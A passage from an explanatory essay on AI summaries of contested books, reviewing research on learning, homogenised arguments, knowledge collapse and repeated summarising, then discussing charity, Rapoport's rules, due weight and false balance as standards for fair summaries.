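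In Melumad and Yun's experiments, people who used an LLM spent less time on the task than people who used search. In Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's study, chatbot users spent more time than search users, about eight minutes compared with five and a half. The extra time may have offset some of the learning lost by getting a ready-made answer, though Yu and Karatoprak Ersen did not test this.

Their result does not rule out a modest difference. They planned the study to detect an effect of about d = 0.5, so they could easily have missed one the size of the attitude shifts in Xu's experiment. The topics were also familiar, and many people already know the main arguments about them. With a new book whose thesis is unfamiliar, readers would have more to learn and could miss more by reading only a summary.

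Smaller studies have had mixed results. *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025) compared learning with an LLM and with a search engine among 20 people and found no broad difference in what they learned. *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (2024) compared chatbots and search engines with traditional books. People who used a chatbot picked up more key concepts in a limited time, but those who used books retained more. The paper recommends using an LLM for a first overview and then turning to a book.

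### Whether readers go on to the original

That advice works only if people open the book, and on search pages many stop at the summary. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary about 1% of the time. The summary may not explain the whole gap, because Google showed summaries more often for searches phrased as questions, which a short answer may satisfy.

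Melumad and Yun tested whether offering sources would help by giving people an LLM that supplied live web links alongside its answers. Once participants had the summary, Melumad writes, they "weren't motivated to dig deeper into the original sources", and they still came away with shallower knowledge than people who used ordinary search results. Adding references to a book summary may therefore do little for most readers, though it still helps the few who check them.

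Karell and colleagues note that Wikipedia reported a substantial drop in traffic and blamed it on generative AI. Some of the lost visitors may have read Wikipedia's content in condensed form, because AI summaries draw on it.

But people who click less on a results page do not necessarily explore less overall. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) report findings consistent with people exploring more when they use LLMs, along with a shift in which parts of the web get their attention. They add that little is known about how LLMs change what people do on the rest of the web.

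No study seems to have measured whether AI summaries raise or lower the reading or sales of the books they cover. A summary could put off some readers and attract others. Suppose 1,000 people read a summary of the book on compulsory voting. Fifty had planned to read the book, and 20 of them now feel they know enough. Of the other 950, 30 become curious enough to read it. The book gains 10 readers overall, and sales figures would show that gain but not the 20 readers it lost.

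If a summary of a contested book attracts mainly people who agree with the author and puts off mainly people who disagree, the book will have more readers but fewer who are likely to test its arguments.

### Naomi Baron's worry

The linguist Naomi Baron, who has long studied how people read on paper and on screens, worries that people who let AI do their reading will lose practice in following a long argument, interpreting it for themselves and connecting it with what they already think. They would also lose the experience of reading, which a list of main points cannot supply. If Baron is right, even a perfectly faithful, balanced and calibrated summary could do harm, because the loss comes from skipping the reading.

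One reply is that most people who read a summary of a book would never have read the book. Most people have time for only a small fraction of the contested books published each year, and they lose little practice by reading a summary if they would otherwise have read a headline or nothing. Summaries may also help them choose which books to read in full.

Evidence from education also gives optimists some support. *The calculator analogy* describes four large reviews from 2025, each combining many earlier studies, which found that LLM use tends to be associated with better achievement and moderately better reasoning. However, one of the four found that the effects on students' autonomy, which is closer to what Baron fears people will lose, were smaller and more fragile.

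Feeling engaged is not a reliable sign of learning. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement but scored lower on a test than students who used traditional methods. Readers who enjoy discussing a book with a chatbot could overestimate how well they understand it.

The reply also fails for people who would otherwise have read the book. Students are the clearest example, because teachers assign books partly for the practice of reading them, and a summary replaces that practice as well as the information.

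### Weeks later, and with a whole book

Xu, Shu, Karell and their colleagues all tested people within minutes of reading. An opinion that shifts by a quarter of a standard deviation might revert by the next day, or might last if the reader repeats the argument to a friend. Karell and colleagues call for tests of more than immediate recall. *The calculator analogy* notes that LLMs are too new for long-term studies of their effects.

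Changes of opinion caused by AI can last, at least in some conditions. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo weakened people's belief in a conspiracy theory, and that the effect lasted at least two months. But the model answered each person's own reasons in those conversations, so the effect of a short summary skimmed once may fade much faster.

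None of these experiments randomly assigned people to read a contested book or an AI summary of it. Their results may not carry over to book summaries, because a reader who knows that a summary reports one author's case may be more sceptical than someone reading an unsigned overview at the top of a search page. A summary could also be less persuasive than the book, because readers spend several hours with a book and see stories and evidence that a summary leaves out.

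Cost is one reason for the gap. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations takes about 250 people in each group. Xu and colleagues paid participants about $13 an hour for a task that took less than five minutes. At that rate, paying 250 people to spend eight hours each on a book would cost about $26,000, before any follow-up. Some readers would also give up partway through, and if those who disliked the argument gave up most often, the book would look more persuasive than it was.

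## What happens when many people rely on the same few summarisers

If a summary leaves out an objection, its reader can still hear the objection from a friend who learned about the book from another source, unless that source left it out too.

Suppose ten members of a reading group each read a different review of a book on compulsory voting. Each review has a 60% chance of leaving out the objection that fines fall hardest on the poor, and the reviewers choose independently. The chance that all ten leave it out is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.006, so in more than 99 groups out of 100 somebody can raise the objection. If all ten members instead read the same summary, which also has a 60% chance of leaving the objection out, nobody can raise it in 60% of groups.

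Each member has a 40% chance of learning about the objection either way, so testing readers one at a time would show no difference. But the two cases differ in whether the members can correct one another.

LLMs fall between these two cases, because they write a new summary for each request but may make similar choices each time. Suppose a model leaves out obscure objections 90% of the time and well-known ones 15% of the time, and 60% of objections are obscure. On average it still leaves out an objection 60% of the time. But ten separate summaries will all leave out a randomly chosen objection about 21% of the time, roughly 35 times as often as ten independent reviews would.

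Nobody seems to have measured this kind of correlated omission in summaries of contested books, but there are signs that models share habits. Alessa and colleagues found that summaries from every model they tested were slightly closer in meaning to the beginning of the source than to the middle or end. The gap was small, and in the tests on court opinions and novels, the summaries also represented endings well. None of the three studies found that models favoured the middle.

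If readers all miss the same things, the result is homogenisation, a fall in the variety of accounts, arguments or opinions across a population.

### Summaries made from summaries

A blogger may turn an AI summary into a post. A search engine may then show the post to another model, or a later model may train on it. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films ever made and then writes an article from it unaided. Software that detects AI text would not flag the article, although its substance is the model's answer. The paper also reports simulations in which a model's responses collapsed when it retrieved its own earlier writing.

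Psychologists have studied retelling since 1932, when Frederic Bartlett published experiments that resembled the telephone game. One person reads a text and writes down what they remember, the next person does the same with that version, and so on. Researchers call this a transmission chain.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, used the January 2023 version of ChatGPT in place of the people in five earlier experiments. ChatGPT shortened the material from each experiment, then shortened its own summary twice more. It favoured the same kinds of content that people had. In a story about a dinner party, it kept slightly more of the details that fitted gender stereotypes, such as a wife cooking, than of those that didn't, such as her going out for drinks. It also favoured bad events over good ones and gossip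 over everyday facts. The gap was widest for threats. For example, it tended to keep warnings about injuries from a report on a running shoe and drop neutral details.

That model is long out of date, but one result is still worth knowing: most of the change happened in the first summary.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models and 20 starting texts. They were looking for attractors, which are states that texts drift towards wherever they start. They fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text, such as its length, from the same property of the original:

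final value = *I* + *s* × starting value

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain eventually brings the value to the attractor, *I* ÷ (1 − *s*), and does so faster when *s* is closer to 0. With *I* = 4 and *s* = 0.2, the attractor is 5. A text that starts at 0 ends the first chain at 4, and one that starts at 10 ends it at 6.

The pull was strongest for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, which quickly fell to almost nothing. It was weaker when the researchers told models to rephrase a text without changing its meaning than when they told them to continue it. The direction of change also varied between models. GPT-3.5, for instance, made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini made them longer. Chains that pass through several models might therefore converge less than chains that use only one.

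Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran the fullest later test, in *Lost Before Translation*. They told Gemini 3.0 Flash to pass "the important parts" of a text to the next AI agent, repeated this for 100 steps, and ran each chain 100 times. They then had the model write a final version for a human reader.

One text was an invented 195-word news story about a city council that voted to renovate three libraries. The researchers listed 26 details in it, of which about nine survived. Most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but hedges, such as a warning that the budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step. The story also shrank to about 50 words, so many details had to be dropped.

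People who read the original answered four factual questions correctly 81% of the time, compared with 42% for people who read the final version. Among those who read the final version, 88% knew what share of residents supported the plan, but only 1% could name the councilman who had opposed it.

Another test used ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. Their assertiveness scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 at the start and were all close to 4.4 at the end. So a cautious author and a dogmatic one would end up sounding much alike. Readers rated the final versions of both a tentative and an assertive paragraph as more credible than the originals.

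A third text described three perspectives on data privacy and said that every option involved trade-offs. The final texts kept an average of only 0.91 of the three perspectives, and 59% still acknowledged the trade-offs. The researchers counted perspectives by keyword, so they may have missed some paraphrases. The texts also became less about what different people thought and more about frameworks and principles. A reader of a debate summarised this way might learn which factors matter without learning who disagrees about them.

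The final percentages are a poor guide to what three or four retellings would do, because no book reaches a reader through 100 copies of the same model, and a person in a real chain can go back to the book. The early steps are more informative, and evidence from them suggests that even one or two retellings can remove many of an author's caveats.

### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) uses a simulation to explore where this could lead. It defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is available and useful. The model is meant to represent choices such as whether to read a whole book or a two-paragraph LLM summary.

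The simulation represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people each choose to pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample that comes only from the middle, or do nothing. The 100 most recent samples form a second curve, which represents public knowledge.

People earn more the further their sample moves public knowledge towards the truth. They can't know this reward in advance, so they estimate it from earlier rounds. When too many people buy AI samples, the tails of public knowledge thin out and rare ideas become more valuable. Some of those who notice this should then go back to paying full price.

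Every ten rounds, a new generation takes the current state of public knowledge to be the full range of ideas. If the tails have thinned, the new generation looks for ideas within a narrower range, and the AI cuts the tails off that range too. Peterson says a generation could also be a round of AI systems summarising one another's work.

Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two curves are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 if AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 if they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 if they were 50% cheaper. The paper's main result is that a 20% discount leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount. Its figure for the 50% discount is 3.2 times, which doesn't match its own distances, since 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.

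These numbers come from settings that Peterson chose, not from data about readers, and several changes to the settings weaken or prevent the collapse:

- If there are no new generations, the tails thin but don't keep shrinking.
- If people learn quickly which samples are valuable, they buy more full ones.
- If the AI covers ideas up to two standard deviations from the middle, instead of 0.75, the effect is minimal.

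The model also treats rare ideas as part of the truth. In a real dispute, some rare objections are important and others are wrong, so the simulation cannot show whether losing them would bring public opinion closer to the truth or take it further away.

Researchers have found different safeguards in other models. Rogers' paradox is the finding, from the study of cultural evolution, that easy copying need not leave a population better off, because copied knowledge goes out of date as fewer people find things out for themselves. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues that added an AI system people could copy from. The paradox still held unless people could learn for themselves after copying had failed them. People can do this only if they notice the failure, as a gardener does when bad advice kills a plant. Someone who reads a summary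 may never find out that it left out an objection.

People may also stop producing the accounts that everyone else relies on. The MIT Stone Center's research brief *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) points out that an engineer who fixes a rare bug benefits mainly from the fix, while writing it up on a public forum mostly helps others. Someone who reads a difficult book and publishes a careful review is in much the same position.

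*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) assesses an economic model in which AI replaces human effort without replenishing shared knowledge. It concludes that a collapse of shared knowledge is a real risk but not guaranteed. The model's result depends on how strongly people's effort responds to AI, which nobody measured for the model, and on a doubtful assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge.

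### Essays by five companies' models

Using several models protects against correlated omission only if the models differ. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much they differ when they argue about public questions. The models wrote opinion essays, not summaries, so each had to choose its own argument instead of reporting an author's.

The researchers collected 1,487 human-written essays from *The New York Times*'s Room for Debate and from forums in *Boston Review*. They asked GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax models the same questions. An LLM then identified the arguments in each essay and judged which of them substantially overlapped. On main arguments, its overlap judgments matched each of two human annotators' 93% of the time.

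The table shows the share of arguments that were unique, meaning nobody else in the same group made substantially the same one. The models received only the question.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting points for a shared main argument, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting points for a shared main argument, *Boston Review* | 42.2% | 16.3% |

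For the main arguments, the researchers picked one representative argument per model, so the 3.4% measures how often one company's model argued something the other four did not.

One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued for keeping essential hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same. Others wrote about religious purification, how ideas of hygiene vary between cultures, or how advertising exploited people's social anxieties.

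In the *Times* debates, 77% of the models' arguments overlapped with at least one human writer's. In debates with two clear sides, 63.4% of the models' essays took a strong position, compared with 76.1% of the human essays. The models also relied more than people did on general principles for support, and less on specific cases or concrete proposals.

The *Times* invited its contributors, and an editor assembling a debate has good reason to choose people who disagree. A random group of readers would probably repeat one another more, so the difference between models and people in general may be smaller than the table suggests. Kim and colleagues also warn that a distinctive argument is not necessarily a better one. Memorisation does not seem to explain the gap, which remained in recent *Boston Review* forums (84.0% against 35.6%).

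Training may encourage the sameness. Kim and colleagues gave pairs of essays to six automatic evaluators, including two trained to predict human preferences. Each evaluator favoured essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones in 59% to 75% of debates. Training a model to score well with such evaluators could make its arguments more conventional.

A summary of a supplied book should vary less than an essay, because the book limits what the summary can say. The results are more likely to apply when someone asks a chatbot for the main arguments about compulsory voting without giving it a text, because the model then has to choose the arguments itself.

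### How varied models' answers are

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of claims that models make about the world. They sent 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics to 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. They split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning.

They scored variety with Hill-Shannon diversity, a measure ecologists use to count species. If *p* is the share of all claims that belong to one group, the score is exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), summed over all groups. Two groups of equal size score 2. If one group contains 90% of the claims and the other 10%, the score falls to about 1.4, because most readers will see the same claim.

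Diversity rose over time in every family of models except Alibaba's Qwen. GPT-5 was the most varied, with an average score of 2,621. But Google search results, up to 40 per topic, scored 3,110, about 19% more, and the method probably understated their variety. Larger models tended to be less varied than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suggest this is because larger models memorise more. False claims also count towards the score, so some of the smaller models' variety may have come from making more mistakes.

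Models can often give more varied answers than they do by default. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked models 100 times to write about a famous physicist. The models named only about 6% of the physicists on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. When asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, they gave Euclid's proof every time, although mathematicians know at least 200 proofs. More insistent requests recovered some of the missing variety, but a substantial gap remained.

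*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) points to another remedy, a more varied set of models. The essays suggest that this helps, but only partly. When Kim and colleagues asked for varied arguments, a typical model produced about half of the arguments the human writers had made, and all five models together produced 73.9% of them.

### Reasons to think the worry is overstated

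Encyclopedias, news agencies and study guides gave many people the same account long before LLMs existed. *RAG Collapse* acknowledges that writers who all rely on Google's top results create a similar problem without using AI. A shared account can also be useful, because a discussion is easier when everyone starts from the same facts. In the reading group, all ten members know about the objection 40% of the time if they share an account, but almost never if they read different reviews.

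Wright and colleagues' search results were more varied than any model's answers, which suggests that LLMs could still narrow the range of what people read. But this applies only to people who would otherwise have read widely, and hardly anyone opens 40 pages on a topic. If 200 people read only the first result, they all see the same page, while 200 separate answers from GPT-5 would almost certainly vary more. Nobody seems to have measured whether the accounts that a whole population reads have become more alike.

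Unlike a study guide, which covers one book, a single model may summarise thousands. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that similar outputs are not a problem in themselves, but become one when a few systems distribute much of what people know. People tend to think the issues they hear about most are the ones that matter, so a handful of companies could influence the political agenda.

Summaries may also bring difficult books to people who would never read them, though no study seems to have tested how often AI summaries do this. Wider access does not remove the risk of correlated omission. Suppose 100 people read different reviews of the voting book, each with a 40% chance of including the objection about the poor. About 40 of them will learn about it. If 1,000 new readers share one AI summary with the same 40% chance, an average of 400 will learn about the objection, ten times as many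 as before, but there is a 60% chance that none of them will. The people who read the reviews can then tell them about it, as long as they haven't switched to the summary as well. Peterson similarly recommends that for every hundred people who read a one-paragraph summary of a book, somebody should read the book itself and point out the distortions.

More specific prompts can restore some variety. Peterson asked models from 2024 or earlier what philosophers say human well-being depends on. Adding "diverse" to the question made little difference. Asking for philosophers from a particular region, such as China or the Islamic world, raised the evenness of the answers from 0.55 to 0.86, where 1 means that every possible answer is equally common. Likewise, someone looking for objections to a book may do better to ask what trade unionists or libertarians say about it than to ask for a balanced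 view. But a newcomer to the debate may not know which critics to ask about.

In Wright and colleagues' tests, giving the model web pages to work from raised the average diversity score from about 940 to about 1,600. It helped most on topics where the search results were varied, including American topics. The gain could disappear if AI-written pages come to dominate search results.

### Which ideas gain and which lose

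Arguments that many people already make are the most likely to benefit. When Kim and colleagues pooled the varied essays from all five models, the essays contained 98.1% of the arguments that several human writers had made, but 67.8% of those that only one writer had made. In the public consultations, summaries also represented unusual opinions less well than common ones. Because these studies used different texts and methods, the evidence that rare arguments are represented less well is fairly firm. The size of this effect in summaries of books is unknown.

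Whether an argument survives may also depend on which other arguments appear with it. Ghafouri and Ferrara repeatedly passed two texts through a model, one on whether to allow apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family homes and the other on whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Each text contained two arguments that they expected people to find strong and two that they expected people to find weaker. After 100 steps, the texts kept 25% of the key terms from the strong arguments and 14% of those from the weaker ones. When the model received only one argument at a time, the difference was small or absent. The environmental argument for apartments kept 34% of its key terms on its own, but only 14% alongside the other three arguments.

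This is weaker evidence, because it comes from one model and eight arguments. Competition seemed to hurt the weak arguments more than the strong ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). "Strong" here means that people readily think of an argument and find it persuasive, whether or not it is correct, so a valid but technical objection to a popular book would count as weak.

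Models also seem to underrepresent knowledge recorded mainly in languages other than English. Wright and colleagues asked models in English about people and events from eight countries where another language has a large Wikipedia. For five of the countries, the answers matched the English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language one, and the opposite didn't happen for any country. An English-speaking reader who asks about a Brazilian polemic may therefore get a foreign view of it, though nobody has tested this with books.

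The evidence on emotional content is mixed. Threats survived in Acerbi and Stubbersfield's chains, and fear survived better than anger in the browser summaries. After 100 steps, the text about the controversial speaker left readers more concerned about safety than the original did. Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested social media posts about changing jobs. Anxious posts almost always stayed anxious through 100 steps, but when the researchers then asked for a version for a human reader, only 27% were still mainly anxious and more than half had become hopeful. Disgust, which included moral condemnation, almost never survived the chain. A book that warns of a danger may therefore keep more of its force than one that condemns a wrong, but this is little more than a guess.

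There is no good evidence that repeated summarising consistently favours one political side. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, arguments for the two proposals kept 19% of their key terms and arguments against them kept 20%. Studies of slant in single summaries have produced conflicting results about its direction. But if most readers used the same product, even a small slant on one topic would reach nearly all of them.

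## What a fair summary of a contested work requires

Philosophers and debaters worked out rules for restating other people's arguments long before LLMs existed. These rules help with cases that fidelity, balance and calibration do not resolve, such as a sentence with two plausible meanings or an author who ignores all the contrary evidence.

A hypothetical book argues that primary schools should abolish homework. The author calls homework "theft of childhood" and writes that it does nothing for learning. The evidence comes from one city, where 20 schools that dropped homework did as well in tests a year later as 20 that kept it. One of the ten chapters addresses the objection that homework shows parents what their children are learning, and suggests a weekly letter instead. Several larger studies from other countries have found that homework brings small gains in arithmetic, but the author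 mentions none of them.

### The principle of charity

Under the principle of charity, an interpreter prefers the reading that makes a statement most reasonable. In Neil Wilson's original 1959 version, an interpreter takes a name to refer to whatever makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. W. V. Quine applied the principle to translating an unknown language, and Donald Davidson argued that nobody could understand anyone else without it. Textbooks on reasoning then adopted it for arguments. Suppose a book uses evidence from 40 schools to argue that homework "does nothing for learning". This could mean that homework doesn't raise test scores or that no child has ever learned anything from it. A charitable reader would choose the first meaning, because the evidence at least bears on it.

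Trudy Govier, in *A New Approach to Charity*, distinguishes strong and moderate versions of the principle of charity. Under the strong version, a reader interprets an argument as rationally as possible, even when there are good signs that the author meant something worse. Under the moderate version, a reader chooses the most plausible interpretation only when the wording, context and apparent purpose support several equally. Govier defends the moderate version, but it still needs a rule for the usual case, in which the support is not exactly equal.

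Strong charity can remove the point an author is making, as in an example from Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett that Govier discusses. Hegel wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. A translator could make the sentence more sensible by removing the contradiction, but Hegel was arguing that motion is contradictory.

In *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, Stevens traces such failures to the point of view the interpreter takes. An interpreter using egocentric charity looks for a reading that they would find strong themselves. One using emic charity looks for the reading that explains why the author finds the argument strong, which requires learning how the author sees the world. Stevens thinks emic charity is not enough, because an interpreter can understand someone's reasons perfectly without considering whether they might be good. The remedy is to use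 both kinds of charity, starting with the emic.

Stevens writes about people arguing with each other, but an LLM seems especially prone to the egocentric kind. When an unusual argument resembles a familiar one, the LLM is more likely to write the familiar one. The homework author might object mainly that schools have no right to children's evenings, and a summary might turn this into the common complaint that homework causes stress. Authors would find that hard to protest, because Stevens notes that people who correct a well-meant improvement risk causing resentment.

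Charity to an author can also be unfair to the author's critics. Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, use the term "iron man" for an argument that somebody has made stronger than its author did, the reverse of a straw man. In one of their examples, the television interviewer Lesley Stahl asked the Republican politician Eric Cantor how his party's opposition to tax rises fit with the fact that Ronald Reagan had raised taxes. Cantor denied that Reagan had. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that Reagan had lowered taxes overall, which was a better claim but not the one Cantor had made. This defence made Stahl look ill-informed, even though she was right.

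Some interpreters avoid the problem by not trying to improve the argument. Lander University describes a "textual" reading of the principle of charity, in which the interpreter restates the plain meaning of the words even if the author's wider purpose suggests something else. This rule is safer for a summary when the text is clear. Charity is useful when the text has two possible readings, and in those cases a summary can often quote the phrase so that readers can see the ambiguity.

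### Rapoport's rules

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist, set out an ethics of debate in *Fights, Games, and Debates*, published in 1960. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later condensed it into four rules for critics, which The Marginalian's *How to Criticize with Kindness* (2014) reproduces:

1. Restate the other person's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that they thank you and wish they had put it that way.
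2. List the points on which you agree, especially any that are not widely accepted.
3. Mention anything you have learned from them.
4. Only then criticise.

Under the first rule, the original author judges whether a summary is faithful. This catches faults that a claim-by-claim check would miss, such as when a summary gets every fact right but misses the point of the book. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, observes that critics almost never follow the rule and that doing so may often not be worth the effort. But Muehlhauser finds it very valuable when someone does, because it saves time for outsiders forming a first impression of a debate. People who ask for AI summaries are often in that position.

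However, an author may be delighted with an iron man. If a summary replaced the homework author's 40 schools with a better argument, the author might wish to have put it that way, but readers would credit the book with an argument it doesn't contain. An author can also reject an accurate summary because it makes a weakness too plain. Dennett recommended the rules partly to make an opponent more receptive to criticism, which is a different aim from informing a third person.

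Rapoport's second principle may suit summaries better than Dennett's version. Rapoport asked debaters to find the "region of validity" of the other side's position, meaning the circumstances in which it holds. For the homework book, that might be schools like the ones in the study, judged by test results after a year. A summary that stated those limits could present the book's evidence as real without extending it to every school.

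### The ideological Turing test

A computer passes a Turing test if a judge cannot reliably tell it from a person in conversation. The economist Bryan Caplan adapted the idea on Econlib (2011) after Paul Krugman claimed that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives could not explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, proposed joining a chat room with five liberal social scientists. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would take the same test among libertarians.

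The judges hold the view being explained, so an explanation fails if they would find it ridiculous. To test summaries this way, researchers could mix one AI summary of the homework book with five by people who admire it, then ask 60 other admirers to pick out the AI's. If they were guessing, about 10 would choose correctly. If 30 did, something in the AI's summary would have distinguished it from the others.

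An imitation of an opposing view may fail for reasons that have little to do with its argument. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) describes a libertarian's attempt to write as a liberal. More readers thought the attempt had failed than thought it had succeeded. The readers were more suspicious because they already knew who had written it, but the piece also lacked aggressive rhetoric.

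A summary could also pass the test without being faithful to the book. The test checks whether someone can speak for a side, and Caplan grants that it works less well for highly idiosyncratic views. An LLM trained on a thousand complaints about homework could write a convincing one without access to this book. Caplan treats passing as a sign of objectivity and wisdom in a person, who has to make an effort to understand opponents. Passing would be weaker evidence of understanding in a model trained to imitate writing from all sides. The test can expose a caricature, but confirming that the argument is this author's requires comparing the summary with the text.

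### Proportion in the book and in the debate

What counts as balanced depends on whether a summary should reflect the proportions of the book or of the evidence on its subject. A 300-word summary proportionate to the homework book would devote about 30 words to the parents' objection and none to the larger studies. A 300-word encyclopedia entry on whether homework works would give much of its space to those studies and might not mention the book.

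Page counts are only a rough guide to how much space a summary should give each part of a book. An author may devote 40 pages to a story about one exhausted child and half a page to the assumption on which the whole case depends. The summary should give that assumption more room than its length suggests.

The best-known rule for representing the wider debate is Wikipedia's. Its neutrality policy requires articles to represent all significant views published in reliable sources, in proportion to each view's prominence in those sources. Wikipedia's editors call this due weight. Support among the general public and the editors' own opinions don't count. A view with very few supporters may get no space in a general article, which is why the article on the Earth has no section on modern flat-Earth belief.

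Editors may describe a minority view at greater length in an article devoted to it, but they must still refer to the majority view where it is relevant and must not write the whole article from the minority's perspective. An article about a one-sided book is a similar case. The policy also bars editors from presenting opinions as facts, or facts as mere opinions.

Journalists have had trouble with the opposite fault, false balance, which is giving two sides equal treatment when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that it was entirely natural, although climate scientists had largely accepted the first. A follow-up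 by Maxwell Boykoff found that the problem had mostly disappeared from American papers by 2006.

In experiments published in 2016, Derek Koehler tested how quoting an expert from each side affects readers' sense of expert agreement. Participants saw how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various statements, and some also read a comment from an economist on each side. The comments made people worse at telling near-unanimous panels from divided ones, even though they had seen the numbers. An AI summary that says "most researchers disagree" and then quotes one supporter and one critic could therefore still make readers think researchers are evenly split.

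Due weight works best for factual questions. Researchers can find out whether homework raises test scores, but their expertise doesn't settle whether a small gain in arithmetic is worth an hour of a child's evening. On that question, a fair summary should describe the main values at stake without implying that a majority of experts can decide between them.

### Three ways to treat a one-sided book

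A reader uploads the homework book and types "summarise this". The model could report only what the author argues, add the main objections the author leaves out, or also judge whether the author is right.

Peters and Chin-Yee come close to the report-only position, since they hold that a summary should leave the scope of a text's claims unchanged. A report-only summary tells readers what the author thinks, gives critics an accurate version to argue against, and leaves out the model's own opinions and mistakes about education. But many readers will never look for the other side, and the experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that a one-sided summary can sway even those who have the opposing material on the same page.

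Wikipedia's rule for articles on minority views is close to the second position, which is to report the book and add objections. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar method among the approaches it recommends for political questions. Under this method, called "reasonable pluralism", a model presents all the reasonable viewpoints. Readers learn that a dispute exists and can decide whether to look into it. But somebody has to decide which objections are reasonable, and Fisher and colleagues warn that presenting less credible views as equals can mislead people. A model might also add objections to some books and not to others. If it always added a rebuttal to summaries of books against homework and never to summaries of books supporting it, each summary might look fair, but together they would favour homework.

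Book reviewers regularly take the third position, and Govier gives an argument for it. She discusses a 1984 newspaper column, read by perhaps 100,000 people, which claimed with great confidence and no evidence that nuclear weapons "will not disappear". Govier argues that anyone analysing the column for a large audience would have an ethical obligation to point out that the claim was unclear and, in its strongest form, almost certainly false. The makers of popular chat assistants have a far larger audience than any columnist.

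The size of that audience is also the best reason for a model to hold back from judging a book, because a popular assistant's misjudgement could reach most of the people who ask about it. Zahraei and colleagues also found that models tend to be less faithful to claims they treat as false, so a model that tries to judge a book may misreport what it says.

The second position is the best default for a plain request, provided the objections follow the author's case and are attributed to their source. They add only a sentence or two, which a reader who wants just the author's argument can skip. Someone who asks "What does this author argue?" is asking for the first position and should get it. The third is justified when the evidence clearly contradicts a factual claim, such as a false statement about a medicine, because listing views for and against would mislead readers. Even then, the summary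 should clearly separate the author's argument from the verdict on it.

### When the standards conflict

It is hard for a summary of an angry book to be both faithful and balanced. AI summaries tend to be calmer than their sources, which can get an argument a fairer hearing but hides how the author treats opponents. The word "theft", like "robbing" in the book on compulsory voting, is part of the argument, so a summary should quote it and attribute it to the author. Elsewhere the summary can use plain wording, because it only needs to describe the tone accurately once.

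When an author is overconfident, fidelity to the author's claims conflicts with calibration. Govier's columnist also wrote that "every" totalitarian regime seeks dominion over its neighbours, and Govier offers Albania in the 1980s as a counterexample. A charitable interpreter would change "every" to "most", and would take "will not disappear" to mean in the foreseeable future. Both changes bring the claims closer to the evidence. But Govier worried that readers may accept a bold claim because a weaker one sounds plausible, and the changes conceal that problem. As with the voting book's promise to end child poverty, a summary should report the claim as the author made it and put the evidence next to it.

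Sometimes the two sides disagree about whether there is a dispute. The homework author might insist that the question is settled, while the researchers who ran the larger studies say it isn't. In other cases, an author claims that a question is open and nearly every specialist replies that it was settled long ago. Calling the work "contested" then supports the author's claim that the question is open, while calling the matter "settled" sides with the specialists.

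Wikipedia gives each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, which works until people disagree about which sources are reliable. An author who believes a whole field is corrupt will not accept a count of its papers as evidence. A rule about proportion cannot resolve that disagreement, but a summarizer can at least state who considers the matter settled and why.

The history of continental drift is a reason for summaries to report that experts reject a theory rather than call the theory false. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists did not accept it until the 1960s. A summary written in 1930 would have been correct and useful if it reported that most geologists rejected the theory, but wrong if it called the theory false. Even the correct summary would have discouraged some readers from taking Wegener seriously, so an accurate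 report of expert opinion can still harm a minority that later proves right.

### Whether a summary can be neutral

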